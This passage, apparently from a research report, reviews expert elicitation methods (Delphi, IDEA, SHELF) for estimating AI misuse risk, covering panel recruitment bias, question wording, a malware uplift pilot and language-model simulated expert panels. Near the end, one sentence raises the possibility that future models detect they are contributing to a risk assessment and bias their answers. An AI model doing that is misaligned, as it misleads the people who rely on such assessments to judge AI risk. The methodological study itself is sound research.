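The best measurements of these effects come from energy research, where many teams have asked different experts similar questions. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence*, pooled 16 elicitations in which 169 experts forecast the 2030 costs of nuclear power, solar power, biofuels, bioelectricity and carbon capture. Each expert had given three figures: a best case (the 10th percentile, or P10), a middle estimate (P50) and a worst case (P90). The researchers measured uncertainty as the width of the range relative to the middle estimate:

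uncertainty range = (P90 − P10) / P50

For example, an expert who expects electricity to cost 8 cents a unit, with a best case of 6 and a worst case of 14, has an uncertainty range of (14 − 6) / 8, or 1. A narrower range means the expert is more confident.

The researchers used regression to separate the effects of the expert's background, the survey method, the technology and the assumed level of research funding. Academics gave ranges about 12% wider than experts from industry, mainly because of the nuclear elicitations. European experts gave ranges about 12% narrower than Americans, mainly because of biofuels. Experts questioned in person gave ranges 33% wider than those who answered online or by post, so in this sample the survey method affected the width of the ranges more than employer or region did.

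The in-person ranges were wider because the experts gave more optimistic best cases rather than more pessimistic worst cases. An interviewer may have prompted them to consider possibilities they would otherwise have skipped. Nemet and colleagues also suggest that experts willing to be interviewed may have had a broader view of the uncertainty to begin with. Their data can't separate the two explanations, but they suggest an experiment that could.

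Background also affected how optimistic the experts were, but the direction depended on the technology. Academics gave lower best-case costs than industry experts for nuclear power and carbon capture, higher ones for biofuels, and similar ones for solar power. The researchers suggest that academics and industry had a similar sense of future solar costs because solar plants had been widely built, whereas few companies had recently built nuclear plants in Europe or the United States. If they are right, the choice of experts matters most where practical experience is scarce, as it is for many steps in AI threat pathways. Practitioners also aren't consistently more pessimistic than theorists, so an organiser can't apply a standard correction for background.

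These findings show how confident the experts were but not how accurate. A wider range is an improvement only if experts are otherwise too sure of themselves, which earlier research suggests they usually are. The experts were also forecasting costs, so the same percentages may not apply to the probability that a step succeeds.

### Three panels

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams describes the 14 whom the organisers classed as experts on biological risk in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* They included eight graduate students, four policy researchers, two medical doctors, a professor and two people in advisory or strategic roles, with some people counted in more than one category. Six worked on health security, and only two gave synthetic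 biology or bioengineering as their field.

At the end of the tournament, the experts' median estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100 was 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' 0.01%. But only seven of the 14 experts answered the final survey, compared with 73 of the 89 superforecasters. The organisers had recruited partly through groups working on existential risk, and they warn against treating the panel as representative of experts on biological risk. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* reports that 42% of the tournament's 80 experts had attended an effective altruism meetup. Many members of that movement, which tries to do good as efficiently as possible, work on catastrophic risks.

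Recruitment may explain part of the hundredfold gap, but nobody knows how much. The two groups were much closer on some narrower questions. For instance, the experts expected 0.5 laboratory escapes killing more than 1,000 people by 2050, and the superforecasters expected 0.68. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular pathways, or that the experts had other pathways in mind. A third possibility is that alarm affects answers to broad questions more than answers to narrow ones, which would be a reason to ask about single steps.

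The second panel was larger and closer to government. For *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) ran a Delphi exercise on biological weapons with 59 people. The panel included current and former American officials, academics and people from industry, with backgrounds ranging from biology and medicine to national security, as Ars Technica reported in *No one really knows how likely a bioterrorism attack is* (2015). Their estimates of the chance of an attack affecting at least 100 people within ten years ranged from 1% to 100%, with an average of 57.5%.

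Participants with a background in biology gave lower estimates, and baby boomers were more likely than younger participants to give high ones. The estimates varied so widely that their average mostly reflects who took part, and inviting more biologists would probably have lowered it. The lower average wouldn't necessarily have been more accurate, because the chance of an attack depends on people's intentions as well as their abilities, and biologists have no special knowledge of intentions. Their lower estimates would deserve more weight on whether a particular piece of laboratory work would succeed.

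*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* recruited 272 experts from 37 countries in four ways: emails to a database of authors, conference attendees and professional contacts; nominations by participants; a public form for volunteers; and outreach to professional networks. It could track responses only to the emails and nominations, through which it invited 826 people and received 163 completed surveys (20%). The other 109 experts, 40% of the panel, came through the form and the networks, for which nobody can calculate a response rate.

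The organisers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more concerned than other experts. They also asked participants to rate only the risks they knew about, and specialists may worry most about their own subject. Both effects would tend to raise the estimates, by an unknown amount. One of these estimates is the panel's average of 21% for the chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Dropout is less of a concern here than in the tournament, since 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all three rounds.

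Many of the panellists also co-authored the paper. Authorship gives people a reason to finish, and it lets readers see who many of the experts were. It may also attract people who want their names on a paper about AI risk.

### What organisers can do about it

The simplest remedy is to publish the criteria for joining, so that readers can see whom the organisers meant to include. The 2026 AI risk study screened people at the start of the survey, accepting either relevant work experience or a record of research. Sabra and colleagues (2026), in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence, and diverging threats*, were stricter. For a biosecurity panel in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, they looked for an advanced degree or extensive practical experience, along with several relevant publications and a good reputation. But criteria can introduce their own bias.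 A publication requirement excludes the technicians whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed, and Burgman and colleagues found reputation to be a weak guide to accuracy.

Peer nomination can find people whom the criteria miss, and Sabra and colleagues used it partly because Delphi panels tend to lose members. Organisers can limit the influence of any one circle by starting from several unconnected groups, but they will still miss people who know nobody in any of them.

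Nemet and colleagues recommend mixed panels, because nobody can tell in advance which backgrounds will make a difference. If the organisers report the groups separately, readers can see whether practitioners and theorists disagree, but not which group is right. The combined average still depends on how many of each took part. If ten practitioners put a step at 10% and ten theorists put it at 40%, the average is 25%. With five practitioners and fifteen theorists, it is 32.5%.

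Readers can judge from the response rate how large the bias could be, but not its direction. Suppose 20% of the invited experts reply and their average estimate is 20%. If the others would also have averaged 20%, the low response rate didn't bias the result. If they would have averaged 5%, the average for everyone invited would have been 8%.

Organisers who know something about the people who didn't reply can adjust for known differences between them and the respondents. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) did this using data on every scientist contacted: field, publications, citations, length of career and earlier use of AI. It estimated how likely each kind of scientist was to respond, then reweighted the answers so that the respondents matched the whole group on those traits. This method usually weights each respondent by one divided by their estimated probability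 of responding. If academics reply 40% of the time and industry scientists 10% of the time, each industry reply counts four times as much as an academic one.

Reweighting works only if, among people with the same recorded traits, those who reply would give the same answers on average as those who don't. It would fail if the industry scientists who replied were the ones most worried about misuse and the records had no measure of that worry. It also wouldn't correct for survivorship, since people who gave up on a technique and left the field were never on the contact list.

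## Wording a question about one step

Even a well-chosen panel needs a precise question. Suppose a researcher asks chemists how likely a beginner is to grow a good crystal of alum, a harmless salt used in school science lessons. One chemist pictures a child with a jam jar and answers 20%. Another pictures a chemistry student who can start again after every failure, and answers 90%. The two may agree about the chemistry and differ only because the question didn't specify who the beginner is or how many attempts are allowed.

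### What the organiser has to specify

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018), in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, advise organisers to state details such as the time, the place, the units of measurement and the precision they need. For a step in a threat pathway, the organiser also has to say who is acting, what resources and how much time they have, what counts as success, which earlier steps they have completed, and which AI system they can use. The alum question might become:

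> Imagine 100 first-year chemistry students who had never grown a crystal before this term but have just made a usable seed crystal of alum. Each works alone in a teaching laboratory for 30 days, with ordinary glassware and plenty of alum. They can search the web and use a named version of an AI assistant, but can't ask a teacher. How many will finish with a single clear crystal at least 3 cm across?

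The 30 days matter partly because they allow several attempts. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and attempts are independent, a student with time for three has a 66% chance of at least one success. The definition of success could still be tighter. Chemists can check the 3 cm with a ruler but might disagree about what counts as "clear", so a careful organiser would add a test for clarity, such as whether someone can read print through the crystal.

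The students in the question made their own seed crystals. If a teacher had handed out the seeds, the answer would probably be lower, because students who manage the first step are likely to be more careful than average. Suppose half of a class is careful and half is careless. The careful students have an 80% chance of making a seed and a 60% chance of then growing it, while the careless ones have a 20% chance at each step. Half the class makes a seed, and 52% of those students grow it, so 26% of the class completes both steps. If everyone were given a seed, only 40% would grow it. An organiser who asked about students who were given seeds, and multiplied that 40% by the 50% for the first step, would get 20% instead of 26%.

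If the question names a version of the AI assistant, experts can try it themselves. If it describes a hypothetical system by what it can do, as in the malware pilot, experts have to imagine more, but their answers apply to any later model that fits the description. In both cases, measuring uplift also requires an estimate for the same students with the web but no AI assistant, with every other detail kept the same.

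Hemming and colleagues recommend asking about frequencies ("how many of 100 students") wherever possible, because people interpret them more consistently than probabilities. They also want at least two specialists, ideally from outside the panel, to check the draft for ambiguity.

This detail makes the answer apply to fewer cases. An estimate of what chemistry students could do in 30 days is little help in judging what retired chemists could do in a year. Murray and colleagues faced this trade-off when they built their cyber risk models. They had to describe each scenario in great detail to get credible estimates, so they gave up some breadth.

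### Asking for a range

An expert who answers "40 students" might have watched dozens of beginners try, or might be guessing. Under the IDEA protocol, experts therefore give a range as well as a best estimate, in one of two formats.

The three-step format is for the probability of a single event, such as whether a particular student will succeed. The expert gives the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then a best estimate. The four-step format is for quantities, percentages and frequencies. The expert gives the same three kinds of figures, then says how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest. For the alum question, an expert might give a lowest figure of 20 students, a highest of 50 and a best estimate of 40, with 60% confidence.

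The three-step format leaves out the confidence question because a single event has no observable success rate. The student either grows the crystal or doesn't, so the expert would have to give a probability for a probability, which people find difficult. With 100 students, the number who succeed will fall either inside or outside the expert's range. Murray and colleagues use the four-step format even for the probability that a step succeeds. This makes sense if the experts take the probability to be a success rate over many similar attempts, although nobody may ever be able to count those attempts.

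Small choices of wording affect the answers. Organisers ask for "plausible" or "realistic" limits because an expert could otherwise answer 0 and 100, a range that is certain to contain the truth but gives no information about it. They usually accept confidence levels only between 50% and 100%, since an expert who is 30% confident in a range thinks the truth probably lies outside it. The standard format doesn't define "best guess", so one expert may give an average and another the most likely value. The difference matters if an analyst later fits a probability distribution to the answers.

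Experts give the limits before the best estimate so that they think about how the work could go unusually badly or well before settling on a figure. The order is also supposed to reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number. An expert who writes down 40 first may then set the limits only a few students above and below it. Hemming and Burgman add in *Who to Trust?* that people who consider why their first belief might be wrong look for information they had missed.

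The evidence that asking for the limits before the best estimate helps is weak. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) tested this in three experiments with 550 American and Canadian adults, who estimated percentages such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. Some gave their best estimate first, and others gave it after the limits and the confidence level. People who began with the limits were off by about 20 percentage points on average, compared with about 22 for the others. Eight of the nine comparisons, one for each type of question in each experiment, showed no statistically significant difference, though pooling the experiments showed a small benefit. The ranges were about equally wide in both orders, which is evidence against anchoring on the best estimate.

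The participants were members of an online survey panel, and specialists answering questions about their own work might benefit more from the extra questions. Mandel and colleagues conclude that adding them just to improve the best estimate is not worthwhile. An organiser who needs the limits anyway can ask for them first without any disadvantage.

### Putting ranges on the same scale

In the four-step format, each expert chooses their own confidence level, so the ranges aren't directly comparable. A range of 20 to 50 students means one thing from an expert who is 60% confident in it and another from one who is 95% confident. Before showing the panel its answers, the analyst rescales every range to a common level, usually 80% or 90%:

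new lower limit = B − (B − L) × (S / C)

new upper limit = B + (U − B) × (S / C)

Here L, B and U are the expert's lowest, best and highest values, C is their stated confidence and S is the common confidence level. The expert who answered 20, 40 and 50 students out of 100 with 60% confidence has L = 0.20, B = 0.40, U = 0.50 and C = 60%. To reach S = 80%, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each limit by 80/60, or about 1.33. The lower distance grows from 0.20 to about 0.27 and the upper from 0.10 to about 0.13, so the new range is about 0.13 to 0.53. The best estimate stays at 0.40.

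The formula can produce impossible values. If an expert gives limits of 0.02 and 0.20, a best estimate of 0.10 and 50% confidence, the new lower limit would be about −0.03, which the analyst would replace with zero.

The formula also assumes that the width of a range grows in proportion to confidence, which is only roughly true. If an expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve, going from 60% to 80% confidence would require a range about 52% wider, not the 33% the formula gives. Hemming and colleagues accept the approximation because it is mainly used to let experts compare their answers before discussing them. In their experience, fitting a curve instead makes little difference to the graphs or the discussion, and experts who think the new range misrepresents their view can change it in the second round.

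The four-step format seems to reduce overconfidence more than the simpler approach of asking everyone for an 80% range from the start. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) compared it with an older format, in which the organiser sets the confidence level and the expert gives only the lowest, highest and best values. Across three studies, 79 specialists in public health and ecology estimated disease rates or the sizes of marine animal populations. Overconfidence was about 0.6 of a standard deviation lower with the four-step format, but this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.18).

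Rescaling makes ranges comparable, but it doesn't correct for experts' overconfidence. The specialists' 80% ranges contained the true value only 68% of the time. In Mandel and colleagues' experiments, the figure was between 62% and 67%, whichever order people used.

### The malware pilot

The malware pilot that Murray and colleagues ran in March 2025 shows how much can go wrong with a question about one step. The step was a criminal group developing and deploying malware to attack a large company. The experts judged it five times, each time assuming a more capable AI model.

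The five benchmark tasks that defined those models came from Cybench, a set of 40 problems from security competitions. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each problem, so the organisers could rank the problems by difficulty. The fastest times for the five they chose ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted, but two couldn't attend and two left halfway through. After the organisers excluded the two who misread the question, only five answers remained for each of the three hardest tasks. Each answer was a single probability with no range.

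The organisers' range of 40–65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the benchmark had four harder tasks that the experts didn't consider. The range also hides the experts' disagreement. For the hardest task they did consider, the average was 58%, but none of their final answers fell within that range. Three experts answered 70%, 70% and 75%, and the other two both answered 38%.

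The three high answers came from one discussion group and the two low ones from the other. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model able to solve hard technical problems would help them greatly. The second group thought competition problems were too tidy to represent real operations, and few criminals would know how to use the model well. The organisers had mixed people from different organisations in each group, so the split probably came partly from the separate discussions. Clearer wording might not have removed the split, because the experts disagreed about what the benchmark measures.

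Other disagreements came from the wording. Participants asked what defences the company had, how good the criminals were at using AI and how long they had to complete the step. They also wondered whether a model that "can solve" a task does so every time or only once, and on the first try or after several. The definition of success was also unclear, because the step included deploying the malware but the question mentioned only creating it. An expert who expected the company's defences to catch most malware could reasonably have given a lower number than one who considered only its creation.

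Murray and colleagues fixed part of this in their December 2025 method. They define a model as able to solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten, and they assume it also solves easier tasks but usually fails at harder ones. They also adopted the four-step format, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that nine experts used it to estimate the parameters of their cyber risk models.

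The 25% baseline may have acted as an anchor. For the easiest task, every final answer was between 25.5% and 30%. The experts may have thought such a weak model would hardly help, or they may have stayed close to the number they were shown. The pilot can't separate these explanations because everyone saw the same baseline. Hemming and colleagues recommend withholding background data until experts have made their first estimates. In the reef study that *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes, the organisers included past data only where it was public and needed to clarify a question.

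There is good reason to give experts a baseline when asking about uplift. Without one, an expert who thinks criminals usually succeed and another who thinks they usually fail would give very different numbers even if they agreed about AI. But any error in a shared baseline carries over to every answer. If the baseline given were 25% and the true figure 10%, an expert who reached 30% by adding five points for AI should have said 15%. One who reached 30% by raising the baseline by a fifth should have said 12%. The pilot's answers don't show which kind of adjustment the experts made.

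The experts also had only 15 minutes for each task: seven and a half to read about it and make a first estimate, five to look at the others' answers and discuss them, and two and a half to revise. The hardest task had taken the fastest human team five and a half hours. Some experts pointed out that a problem can take that long because it is tedious or because it depends on an obscure fact, but they had little chance to check which applied. Because the tasks came in order of difficulty, some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate each time.

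In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had solved all 35 of the problems it was tested on from Cybench, the pilot's benchmark, in all ten attempts at each. The pilot's scale therefore can't distinguish Mythos Preview from anything stronger. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative about the most capable models and puts more weight on work with real software. Murray and colleagues' later method requires benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum, but their experts will have to start again whenever models approach that maximum.

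## How Delphi and IDEA rounds work

In the malware pilot, experts had a few minutes to compare estimates and revise their own. Larger Delphi and IDEA studies spread the same rounds over weeks. Delphi and IDEA differ in how freely experts can talk to one another and in whether they are supposed to agree.

### Classical Delphi

Suppose five chemists join a Delphi panel on the alum question, which asks how many of 100 students will grow a good crystal. Each receives the question and some briefing material, works alone, and sends the facilitator a number with written reasons. The chemists never meet, and they don't know whose answers are whose. Their first answers are 20, 35, 40, 45 and 80.

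The facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary with the median (40), the spread, and the main arguments for higher and lower numbers. The chemists then answer again, keeping or changing their numbers and explaining why. The facilitator repeats this until the answers stop changing much or the planned rounds are finished, and typically reports the median of the last round. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate in *Scalable Delphi* that a typical three-round study takes three to four months.

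Anonymity helps prevent prominent experts from dominating the group. In an open meeting, a famous professor who says "80" first may pull the others' estimates upwards, and a junior chemist who has watched dozens of students fail at the step may keep quiet. When answers are anonymous, theirs count equally, and experts can change their minds without embarrassment.

But experts who can't talk to each other have trouble clearing up misunderstandings. The chemist who answered 80 may have missed that the students work without a teacher, and a summary of numbers and arguments might not reveal it. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues mention a European plant-health study that used Delphi to elicit probability distributions and ran into long delays. They suspect the experts had too little contact with each other and with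 the facilitator to sort out what the questions meant.

Delphi can also produce false consensus. Suppose the chemists' second answers are 35, 38, 40, 42 and 50. The gap between the highest and lowest has shrunk from 60 students to 15, but the median is still 40. If 75 students would really succeed, the panel is as wrong as before but looks much surer. The one chemist who was nearly right has also moved further from the correct number. According to Hanea and colleagues, critical reviews of Delphi confirm that answers can converge without becoming more accurate. Second answers seem more likely to improve when the feedback includes the experts' reasons as well as their numbers.

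### IDEA, stage by stage

IDEA also collects private estimates, but lets the experts argue between rounds. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a Great Barrier Reef study that ran the whole procedure remotely in five weeks. Its 14 questions were about future measurements, such as water temperature, coral disease and the number of starfish on a particular reef.

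The *investigate* stage began with a conference call on 1 March 2016, in which the organisers explained the purpose and the instructions. They then emailed the questions to the 101 people who had agreed to take part. Participants had two weeks to research the questions alone and answer each in the four-step format, and 76 did so.

Before the discussion, the organisers checked the answers for slips, such as numbers in the wrong boxes, and assigned the 76 people at random to eight groups of nine or ten. They rescaled everyone's ranges to 80% confidence and sent each group a graph of its members' estimates, without names, along with the group average and any comments.

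In the *discuss* stage, participants sent comments and questions to the facilitator for ten days, and she circulated them to the group each day. She asked people with unusually high or low estimates to explain their reasoning, but did not ask anyone to agree. She also rewrote two questions that people had interpreted in different ways. The true figure for the starfish question turned out to be 0.14 per two-minute survey. During the discussion, one participant realised that an answer of 60 was a mistake and corrected it to 0.6, and another had been wrong about which town the reef was near.

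Participants then had six days to fill in a blank form privately in the *estimate* stage. They could keep or change their first answers. In the last stage, *aggregate*, the organisers averaged each group's second estimates.

The Sheffield method (SHELF) seeks more agreement among experts. They first write down their judgments privately, then discuss them with a facilitator. Together they choose one probability distribution to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

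| | Classical Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Full | Estimates are private, but discussion may reveal who holds which view | First judgments are private, the rest is open |
| Discussion | Only through the facilitator's summaries | By email, online or in person, with a facilitator | In a meeting, with a facilitator |
| Consensus | The original aim, though many newer studies drop it | Not an aim | The aim |
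| Final answer | Usually the median or mean of the last round | A mathematical combination of the second private estimates | A distribution the group agrees on |

Methods that rely on the group to reach agreement let experts weigh each other's arguments, but outsiders can't easily check or repeat how they did so. Hanea and colleagues add that such groups are prone to overconfidence and groupthink. IDEA combines the experts' individual estimates with a formula and keeps each one, so decision-makers can see any remaining disagreement.

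Experts on an IDEA panel give private estimates before and after a group discussion. They make the first before seeing anyone else's, so they can't anchor on a colleague's answer. Because the second is also private, an expert who gave way to a forceful colleague in the discussion can still write down a different number. The organisers of a project on whether published research findings would hold up when repeated, described in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, chose IDEA partly because it protects against anchoring and dominance.

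The discussion can still cause herding, in which people move towards the group's answer without hearing a good reason to. A second round also means more work, and tired experts may drop out or resubmit their first answers without reconsidering them. Of the 76 people who completed the first round of the reef study, 18 (24%) withdrew before the second, mostly because they were too busy. The organisers recommend recruiting 10 to 12 people per group to allow for such losses.

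### Tests against known answers

By October 2016, the reef organisers could check 13 of the 14 answers. The last concerned stranded turtles, and the authorities had changed how they counted them. To measure accuracy, the organisers rescaled each question so that the lowest best estimate anyone had given became 0 and the highest became 1. They put the true value, x, on the same scale and scored each best estimate, b, as follows:

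error = |log₁₀[(x + 1) / (b + 1)]|

A perfect estimate scores 0, and an estimate at the opposite end of the scale from the truth scores about 0.3. The median group's error, averaged over the questions, fell from 0.031 in the first round to 0.027 in the second. Six of the eight groups became more accurate and two became less accurate.

Calibration also improved slightly. The median group's 80% ranges contained the true value for 9 of the 13 questions (69%) in the first round and 10 (77%) in the second. The ranges were no wider on average, so the groups hadn't simply become more cautious.

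Of the 58 people who completed both rounds, 44 changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of those became more accurate overall. Individuals who changed a best estimate typically moved closer to the truth about two-thirds of the time. The groups' averages moved closer only 52% of the time, since usually only one or two members had changed their answer to a given question.

Averaging estimates helped more than the second round did. In the first round, before any discussion, the median individual's error was 0.042, about a third higher than the median group's. Pooling all 58 people's estimates did no better than a typical group of five to nine, which is encouraging for organisers who can find only a few practitioners. The best individuals would have been hard to identify beforehand, because neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. The clearest difference was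 between men and women. Men's 80% ranges contained the truth 61% of the time and women's 81%, though the women's ranges were also somewhat wider.

The organisers saw little sign of herding. If anything, participants anchored on their own first answers, changing their best estimates on a median of three of the 13 questions. The study had no control group that answered twice without feedback or discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from answering a second time.

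The other main test concerned world politics. From 2011, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a four-year forecasting tournament with questions such as whether Turkey would release an imprisoned Kurdish leader by a certain date. About 150 people, from self-taught enthusiasts to intelligence analysts, took part in IDEA groups of around ten. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) report in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* that the method did well compared with a simple average of forecasts and a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes. Some results were not statistically significant, possibly because the study was too small.

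Hanea and colleagues analysed the tournament data, again without a control group. Most people who changed their forecasts after the discussion moved closer to what happened. Participants who posted more comments and shared more material also had better scores, though keen participants might have been better forecasters anyway.

In the same data, participants gave narrower ranges after the discussion, but people with narrower ranges weren't reliably more accurate. The most active participants also didn't gain the most confidence, so Hanea and colleagues suspected that people became surer from seeing the others' ranges rather than from hearing their arguments, which would be a mild form of herding. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement*, which also uses forecasts of geopolitical events, reports that communication made the experts' estimates only modestly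 less independent and that better group accuracy made up for it.

All of these questions had answers that anyone could look up within about a year. Most questions about steps in a threat pathway don't, so the tests support using IDEA for AI risk only by analogy. The tests also can't show how well IDEA works when each expert has to answer dozens of similar questions about hypothetical AI systems.

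### Nine cybersecurity experts

The organisers of SaferAI's Delphi study, reported in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, invited 43 cybersecurity specialists with established records, and nine accepted. The experts covered one of the nine cyber risk models, in which criminals extort money from a small or medium-sized company. They made their first estimates in their own time, met in an online workshop facilitated by superforecasters, and then made their final estimates alone.

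The experts had to estimate ten quantities in the model, each at five levels of AI capability, so each expert answered 50 four-step questions per round and gave written reasons. The process took weeks or months, and the workload may have affected the answers. When Lorenz and Fritz later examined the worksheets, 13% of the boxes for reasons were empty. One expert gave the same estimate for all five capability levels of one quantity. Another was asked how much AI would help the criminals but gave an estimate only a third of the baseline value, perhaps because they overlooked the baseline.

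The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage per attack, than about the probability that a step would succeed. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark task that defined the AI's capability became harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

This doesn't necessarily mean the experts knew more about probabilities, because a probability can't exceed 100%. If the baseline is 60%, even the most alarmed expert can't raise it by more than two-thirds. The number of criminal groups has no such limit, so one expert can expect ten groups to become 15 while another expects 150. Any such difference changes the estimate of total damage by the same factor.

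Experts whose best estimates were far from the group average should arguably have given wider ranges, since the disagreement was a reason for doubt. The organisers tested this by correlating each expert's distance from the average with the width of their ranges. The correlations were between 0.08 and 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts' ranges reflected the disagreement but others' hardly did. The organisers couldn't test whether the second round made anyone more accurate, because nobody knows the true values.

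### Language models as panellists

SaferAI had thousands of values to estimate across nine models, too many for human panels to cover, so the organisers used simulated experts for eight of the nine models. They wrote descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds and had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as each one. The simulated experts gave only one round of estimates, because a second round hadn't noticeably improved them in early trials. A human specialist then checked the results for implausible values.

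The organisers also ran the simulated panel on the model that the nine human experts had worked on. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences compounded, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated panel's.

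The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, perhaps because one language model played all five from different descriptions, so their estimates weren't independent. They sometimes estimated that a more capable AI system would help criminals less than a weaker one, even though the organisers had told them it could solve every task the weaker one could.

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels more thoroughly, mainly with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced. Language models played the five invented experts on each panel, as well as the facilitator. Nobody can check an estimate of how likely a hypothetical attack is to succeed, so they began with a question that has a known answer. They hid an AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the panel how other systems had scored, and asked the panel to estimate the hidden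 score.

The estimates were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, and their correlation with the true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98, depending on the benchmark and the model. Guessing the average of the other systems would have been off by 12 to 20 points. When the researchers withheld the names of the systems and benchmarks, most of the correlation disappeared, which suggests that the panels were using the information they received. The panels' ranges were less reliable and contained the true score in only 39–80% of cases. The panels gave just one round of answers, so the exercise tested the estimates but not the Delphi procedure.

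To compare models with human experts, Lorenz and Fritz reran three published studies with two rounds each. In the malware pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed on average by 5 percentage points from those of one of the two human discussion groups, while the two groups' estimates differed from each other by nearly 17 points. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates differed from the same group's by about 13 points and were mostly higher.

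On SaferAI's nine-expert study, the simulated panels again followed the human medians on probabilities but not always on quantities. The baseline was ten criminal groups. With the most capable AI system, the human experts' median was 30 groups, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Claude Opus 4.1's was 175. The third study was a 2019 elicitation on melting ice sheets. For 2050 under high warming, both simulated panels estimated about 65 mm of sea-level rise, while the human median was 120 mm. That study was published before the models' training data ended, so its results may even have been in that data.

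One disagreement in the SaferAI study came from the wording of a question. The worksheet listed the share of victims who pay (30%) and the average amount they pay ($550,000), followed by a question about the average payment. The human experts took this to mean the average among victims who pay. In each simulated panel, four of the five members multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. When the researchers reworded the question, all the simulated members started near $550,000.

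The second round made this misreading worse through herding. In the Claude Opus 4.1 panel, only one member had read the question as intended, and its first answer was $575,000. The facilitator noted in the summary that one expert was much higher than the rest, and that member cut its estimate to $275,000, citing its position as an outlier. The written reasons couldn't have exposed the error, because none of the other members had mentioned the multiplication in theirs. The researchers found it only in the models' step-by-step working, which the panel members didn't see.

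About half of the simulated experts' written reasons cited the panel's average or feedback, compared with fewer than 1% of the human experts' reasons. The human experts' answers also moved closer together in the second round.

Simulated panels are easy to rerun, which is their main advantage. Repeating the nine-expert study with GPT-5.1 cost about $11 and took 11 minutes. When Lorenz and Fritz added ice-sheet observations from after 2018, the simulated panel's median estimates fell by 11–28%. Reconvening the original experts to consider the same data would have been a major project.

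### Why agreement doesn't show accuracy

Estimates that match those of human experts can still be wrong, because the experts may be wrong. In the malware pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates were close to those of the group that gave higher numbers. If the other group was right, GPT-5.1's estimates were wrong too. A simulated panel that disagrees with the humans may also be more accurate than they are. Nobody knows whether 30 criminal groups is a better estimate than 175.

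Two panels can also agree because both stay close to the same baseline. The human and simulated experts each received a baseline for every quantity, and Lorenz and Fritz found that they agreed most where little had changed from it, such as with weak AI systems or in the near future. They agreed less as they had to extrapolate further.

Shared sources have a similar effect. Language models have read many of the reports and papers that human experts rely on, so models and experts may share errors that comparing or discussing their answers would not reveal.

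The benchmark exercise avoids these problems because its answers are known, but it tests a different skill. Participants can estimate a system's score mostly by interpolating from the scores of similar systems, whereas estimating how often criminals would succeed with that system requires knowledge of criminals, victims and defences.

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants were interested in AI-simulated experts, though some doubted that anyone had validated them. The paper also raises a problem of circularity, since the method uses AI systems to judge the danger of AI systems. If future models can detect when they are contributing to a risk assessment, their answers could become biased in ways that are hard to spot. Even if simulated panels proved accurate, policymakers might trust them less than human experts.

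### Can a simulated practitioner supply unpublished experience?

One of the imaginary experts in Lorenz and Fritz's panels was described as having spent ten years defending companies' networks, and another as having worked in an anti-virus laboratory. Such a description can change what a language model focuses on, but it doesn't give the model memories of the work. GPT-5.1 nevertheless referred to its expert's role or background in 19% of its written reasons, while the nine real experts never mentioned theirs.

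The personas' invented careers also made little difference to the estimates. Replacing the five specialists with five identical superforecasters in the malware pilot moved the average estimates by only 2 to 3 percentage points. In the nine-expert study, changing the language model affected the first-round estimates about twice as much as changing the persona. If the personas had contributed real practical knowledge, swapping them should have changed the estimates more.

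Jackson and colleagues conclude that a simulated expert's estimates reflect the model's training. They cite research showing that language models are biased towards contexts well represented in their data. A simulated practitioner's estimates for a laboratory technique would therefore mostly reflect published successes, and not the failures that real practitioners remember.

How much this matters depends on who is right about tacit knowledge. Models may already have absorbed a good deal of it from theses, manuals and online forums if Brent and McKelvey are right, but a simulated bench scientist is closer to a well-read theorist if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right.

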